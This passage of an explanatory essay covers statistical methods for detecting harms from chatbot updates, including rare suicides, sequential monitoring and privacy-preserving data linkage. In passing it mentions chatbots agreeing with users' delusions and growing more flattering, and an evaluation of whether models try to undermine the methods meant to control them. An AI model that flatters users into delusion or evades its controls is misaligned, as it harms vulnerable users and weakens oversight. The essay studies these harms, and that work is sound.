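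A chatbot company could easily repeat NHTSA's mistake through its rules for deleting data. Suppose it keeps flagged conversations for a year but deletes records of ordinary use after a month. An analyst who later counts 100 flagged users in ten weeks on the old version, but finds records of use for only five of those weeks, will calculate twice the true rate. A harmless update will then appear to have halved the risk. To avoid this, the company could save a daily count of users on each version before deleting anything. To compare individuals, it would also have to keep the dates on which each account changed version, though not what anyone wrote.

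### How many events a study needs

Even with perfect records, chance limits what a study can find. Its precision depends mostly on the number of harmful events, not the number of users. If one group has *a* events and an equally large group has *b*, then:

**standard error of log(rate ratio) ≈ √(1/a + 1/b)**

The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would usually detect. It is about 2.8 of these standard errors, because an estimate has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be statistically significant, and the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger than that for the estimate to reach significance four times in five.

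Suppose a company randomly divides 18 million weekly users into two groups of nine million and gives one group an update. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.07%, 6,300 people in each group would show possible signs of psychosis or mania that week. The standard error of the log rate ratio is √(1/6,300 + 1/6,300) = 0.018, and 2.8 times that is 0.05. One week is therefore enough to detect a relative change of about 5% in the rate.

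Suicide is far rarer. KFF's *Suicide Deaths* gives an age-adjusted US rate of 13.7 per 100,000 people in 2024. CDC's *Suicide Data and Statistics* gives 48,824 deaths that year, or about 14.4 per 100,000 without the adjustment. At a yearly rate of 14 per 100,000, about 24 of nine million people would die by suicide in a week. The standard error is 0.29, and the smallest detectable rate ratio is about 2.2. Allowing for the extra deaths in the updated group lowers that ratio to about 2.0, so the study would usually miss an increase smaller than a doubling.

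Attempted suicide lies in between. The CDC estimates that 2.2 million American adults, or about 0.8%, attempted suicide in 2024. The table is based on the assumption that chatbot users have the same rates as the general population.

| Outcome | Events per group in one week | Smallest rise usually detectable in one week | User-weeks per group to detect a 10% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania in chats | 6,300 | 5% | 2.5 million |
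| Attempted suicide | 1,400 | 11% | 11 million |
| Suicide | 24 | About a doubling | 640 million |

Detecting a 10% rise in any outcome takes about 1,700 events per group. With nine million users in each group, it would take about 71 weeks to reach that many suicides per group, and the company would probably have replaced both versions by then.

A rise too small for such a study to detect could still be a disaster. If 900 million weekly users had the US suicide rate, about 2,400 of them would die by suicide each week. A 10% rise would mean about 240 more deaths a week.

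Enlarging only one of the groups helps little, because the smaller group still causes most of the uncertainty. For example, nine million people, or 1% of those 900 million users, could serve as a holdout group. Comparing their 24 deaths with about 2,400 among everyone else lowers the smallest detectable ratio only from 2.2 to 1.8.

The analyst can gain much more by studying the people the update is most likely to hurt. Suppose an update doubles the suicide risk of the 5% of users who talk to the chatbot about personal crises, and their risk was average beforehand. The rate among all users rises by only 5%, and detecting that rise takes about 2.4 billion user-weeks per group. Detecting the doubling among the 5% alone takes about 12 million user-weeks, which a company could collect from 240 million user-weeks of general use. The analyst has to choose these people by what they did before the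 update.

These calculations assume that events are independent. That is reasonable for deaths, but someone who shows signs of mania this week will often show them next week too. Following the same people for ten weeks therefore provides less information about such signs than observing ten times as many people for one week.

### Common signals and rare harms

When a serious harm is rare, analysts can measure something more common, such as flagged conversations, as a proxy for it, but the more common the proxy, the less certain its link to the harm usually is.

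Classifier errors remove part of the advantage of a common proxy. In the earlier example, more than three quarters of the 0.07% of users whom the classifier flagged were false alarms. The two groups of nine million could detect a 5% rise in flagged users, but that would require a rise of about 22% in users who really had signs of psychosis or mania.

A proxy can also change while the harm stays the same. If a gentler model makes people more willing to mention suicidal thoughts, the company will flag more people. Some might get help sooner, so deaths could fall. A proxy can also improve while the harm gets worse. Doctors used to give heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because people with such heartbeats were more likely to die. In 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that two of these drugs raised the death rate.

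An outcome such as an emergency visit avoids some of these problems, because hospital staff record it without reading anyone's chats. But a small effect can be hard to see in national totals, as with first psychotic episodes. Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues found in *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts* that these visits made up a falling share of all US emergency visits between 2021 and 2025. Suicides also fell, from 49,476 in 2022 to 48,824 in 2024, although millions of people started using chatbots in those years. Even if chatbots had caused 500 of the deaths in 2024, nobody could tell from the total.

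A company could use the common signal as an early warning and combine many rollouts to study the rare harm. Ten rollouts with 64 million user-weeks per group would together be enough to detect a 10% rise in suicide. The result would average over ten different updates and be hard to interpret if some made the model more flattering and others less. Grouping the updates by how they changed the model's answers in prompt tests would make the average more meaningful. It would also show whether the updates that raised the common signal most were followed by more deaths, evidence the company needs to trust the signal.

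### Checking the results every week

A company releasing an update in stages will want to check for harm as it goes, so that it can stop the release early. But every check adds another chance of a false alarm. If an analyst tests the accumulated data ten times, each time with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

Vaccine researchers have the same problem. The statistician Martin Kulldorff and colleagues developed the *maximized sequential probability ratio test* (MaxSPRT) for weekly monitoring of new vaccines in American health records. At each check, the analyst compares the number of events so far with the number expected if the vaccine were harmless. If there are more than expected, the analyst calculates:

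**evidence of harm = observed × ln(observed ÷ expected) − (observed − expected)**

The test statistic measures how much better the data fit the observed rate than the expected rate. The analyst raises an alarm if the statistic ever passes a threshold, which is chosen in advance so that the chance of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period is 5%.

Suppose a company plans to monitor an update until it would expect 20 suicides among the update's users. At the US rate, that takes about 7.4 million user-weeks. The threshold for a plan of that length is about 3.6. After 3 million user-weeks, the company expects 8 suicides.

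| Suicides observed when 8 are expected | Evidence of harm | Enough for a single planned test? | Enough for a MaxSPRT alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.3 | No | No |
| 14 | 1.8 | Yes | No |
| 16 | 3.1 | Yes | No |
| 17 | 3.8 | Yes | Yes |

The company has to wait for 17 deaths instead of 14, which is the price of being allowed to look at any time.

This version of the test bases the expected number on past rates, so a news story or a change in who uses the product could set off an alarm. During a staged rollout, the company can use a second version of MaxSPRT that compares people who have the update with people still waiting for it. If the two groups are the same size and the update is harmless, each new event is equally likely to come from either group.

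The 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm is a convention, and a chatbot company could reasonably choose a looser one. A false alarm might delay a chatbot update by only a few weeks, whereas one about a vaccine may frighten people away from it for years. The company might therefore accept a 20% chance of a false alarm to catch real harm sooner.

A test can't detect harm until the data arrive, which takes up to a day for automated flags and may take months for death registries. A weekly check would have come too late to stop the two-day release of the April 2025 update.

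### How outsiders could get the data

Independent researchers have several possible routes to company records. So far, none of them clearly provides everything in the first table.

**Embedded assessors** work inside a company, so they are well placed to see unreleased material, but their assignments are narrow. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations in November 2026 to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from one of the four will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the methods meant to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviours such as deception and manipulation.

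That review could reveal whether OpenAI's tests would catch a manipulative update, but neither project studies what happened to users. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A future project could ask for rollout records and run the comparison inside the company, so no user data would have to leave. Apollo Research obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. That right would be just as valuable in a study of harm, because readers could learn which records the assessors had not seen.

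**California's annual reports** on companion chatbots will be public but will contain very little. *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators, from July 2027, to report how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year and to describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. The reports may contain nothing else, so they won't include the number of users, the model version or the dates of the referrals.

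A yearly total would also hide the effect of a short-lived update. If an update like the one in April 2025 doubled referrals for four days, the total for the year would rise by about 1%. User growth or better detection of distress alone could raise it by more than that.

**European researcher access** is, in principle, the most promising route to data. On 31 August 2026 the EU designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under its Digital Services Act, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra obligations, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. These include assessing risks to users' mental well-being. Officially vetted researchers will be able to request data to study such risks in the EU.

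The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of data that vetted researchers can request, including the content that individual users saw, the results of A/B tests and logs of changes to moderation systems. These could cover much of the company column in the first table. Commercial interests don't automatically entitle a company to refuse a request, although it can ask for stricter security. It can also object that the data don't exist, so researchers can't recover records that it has already deleted.

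But the designation may not cover ordinary chats. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which 159.1 million people in the EU use. They think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the question is open. The EU designated Snapchat for its social network, not for its private messaging. If regulators treat ChatGPT's conversations like Snapchat's messages, researchers may get data about search results but not about the conversations in which people become deluded.

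Regulators can subpoena records that no company would volunteer, as NHTSA did to get Tesla's crash logs. But a regulator may keep the data secret, which prevents outsiders from checking its analysis. NHTSA at first refused to release the Autosteer mileage because it thought this would cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm", so nobody outside could test the 40% figure for two years. A regulator that publishes a rate should at least publish the counts behind it, so that any reader can calculate a confidence interval.

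**Court discovery** lets the parties to a lawsuit demand relevant documents, which might include internal warnings, test results and the version history of a plaintiff's account. Bernard and Hendrix report that similar claims against OpenAI are due to be heard in nine state courts, so several judges may rule on what it must hand over. Discovery can extend beyond the plaintiffs' own chats, as when a federal court in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A random sample like that could be used to estimate how often each model version agreed with users' delusions, if it included dates and versions. It couldn't show who later became ill, and courts often forbid the parties to share such material outside the case.

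### Linking chats to health records

Finding out whether people on one version were more likely to be hospitalized or to die requires linking chatbot accounts to health records, which creates a serious privacy risk. People tell chatbots things they haven't told their doctors or families, and a leak of the linked file could expose these along with their diagnoses. The police, an insurer or a spouse's divorce lawyer might also try to get the file. Some people would stop confiding in a chatbot if they knew such a file existed. Those in the most distress may have the most to lose, whether from being exposed or from no longer confiding.

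Companies already limit which records their own staff can link. At Anthropic, privacy restrictions confined Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts, so they couldn't follow a user across conversations or link a user to hospital records.

The linked file can leave out conversations, because a rate ratio for hospital admissions requires only the dates on which each person had each version and the dates of any admissions. A trusted body, such as a national statistics office, could receive the version dates from the company and the admission dates from hospitals, match them and release only totals. That way, the company wouldn't see the diagnoses and the hospitals wouldn't learn who used the chatbot. The statistics office would still briefly hold a list of chatbot users with psychiatric admissions, so it would have to delete the names as soon as it had matched them. It would also have to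 withhold very small totals, because a single death in a small town can identify someone.

Matching would be imperfect, since many people sign up with only an email address, and some share accounts. Missed matches reduce the number of events, but don't bias the rate ratio if they are equally common in both groups. False matches make a harmful update look less harmful. If a fifth of the admissions matched to users without the update belonged to someone else, and users with the update had as many false matches per person, a true ratio of 1.5 would appear as 1.4.

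Asking users for consent to link their records removes much of the objection, but it also excludes most of the sample. If 100,000 volunteers agreed and a company divided them equally between two versions for twelve weeks, each group would have fewer than two suicides on average. Volunteers could still help researchers study sleep, loneliness or attempted suicide. Studying deaths would require records from tens of millions of people, and no company could realistically ask each of them for permission. A legislature or data protection authority would have to decide whether the study's findings would justify linking those records without consent.
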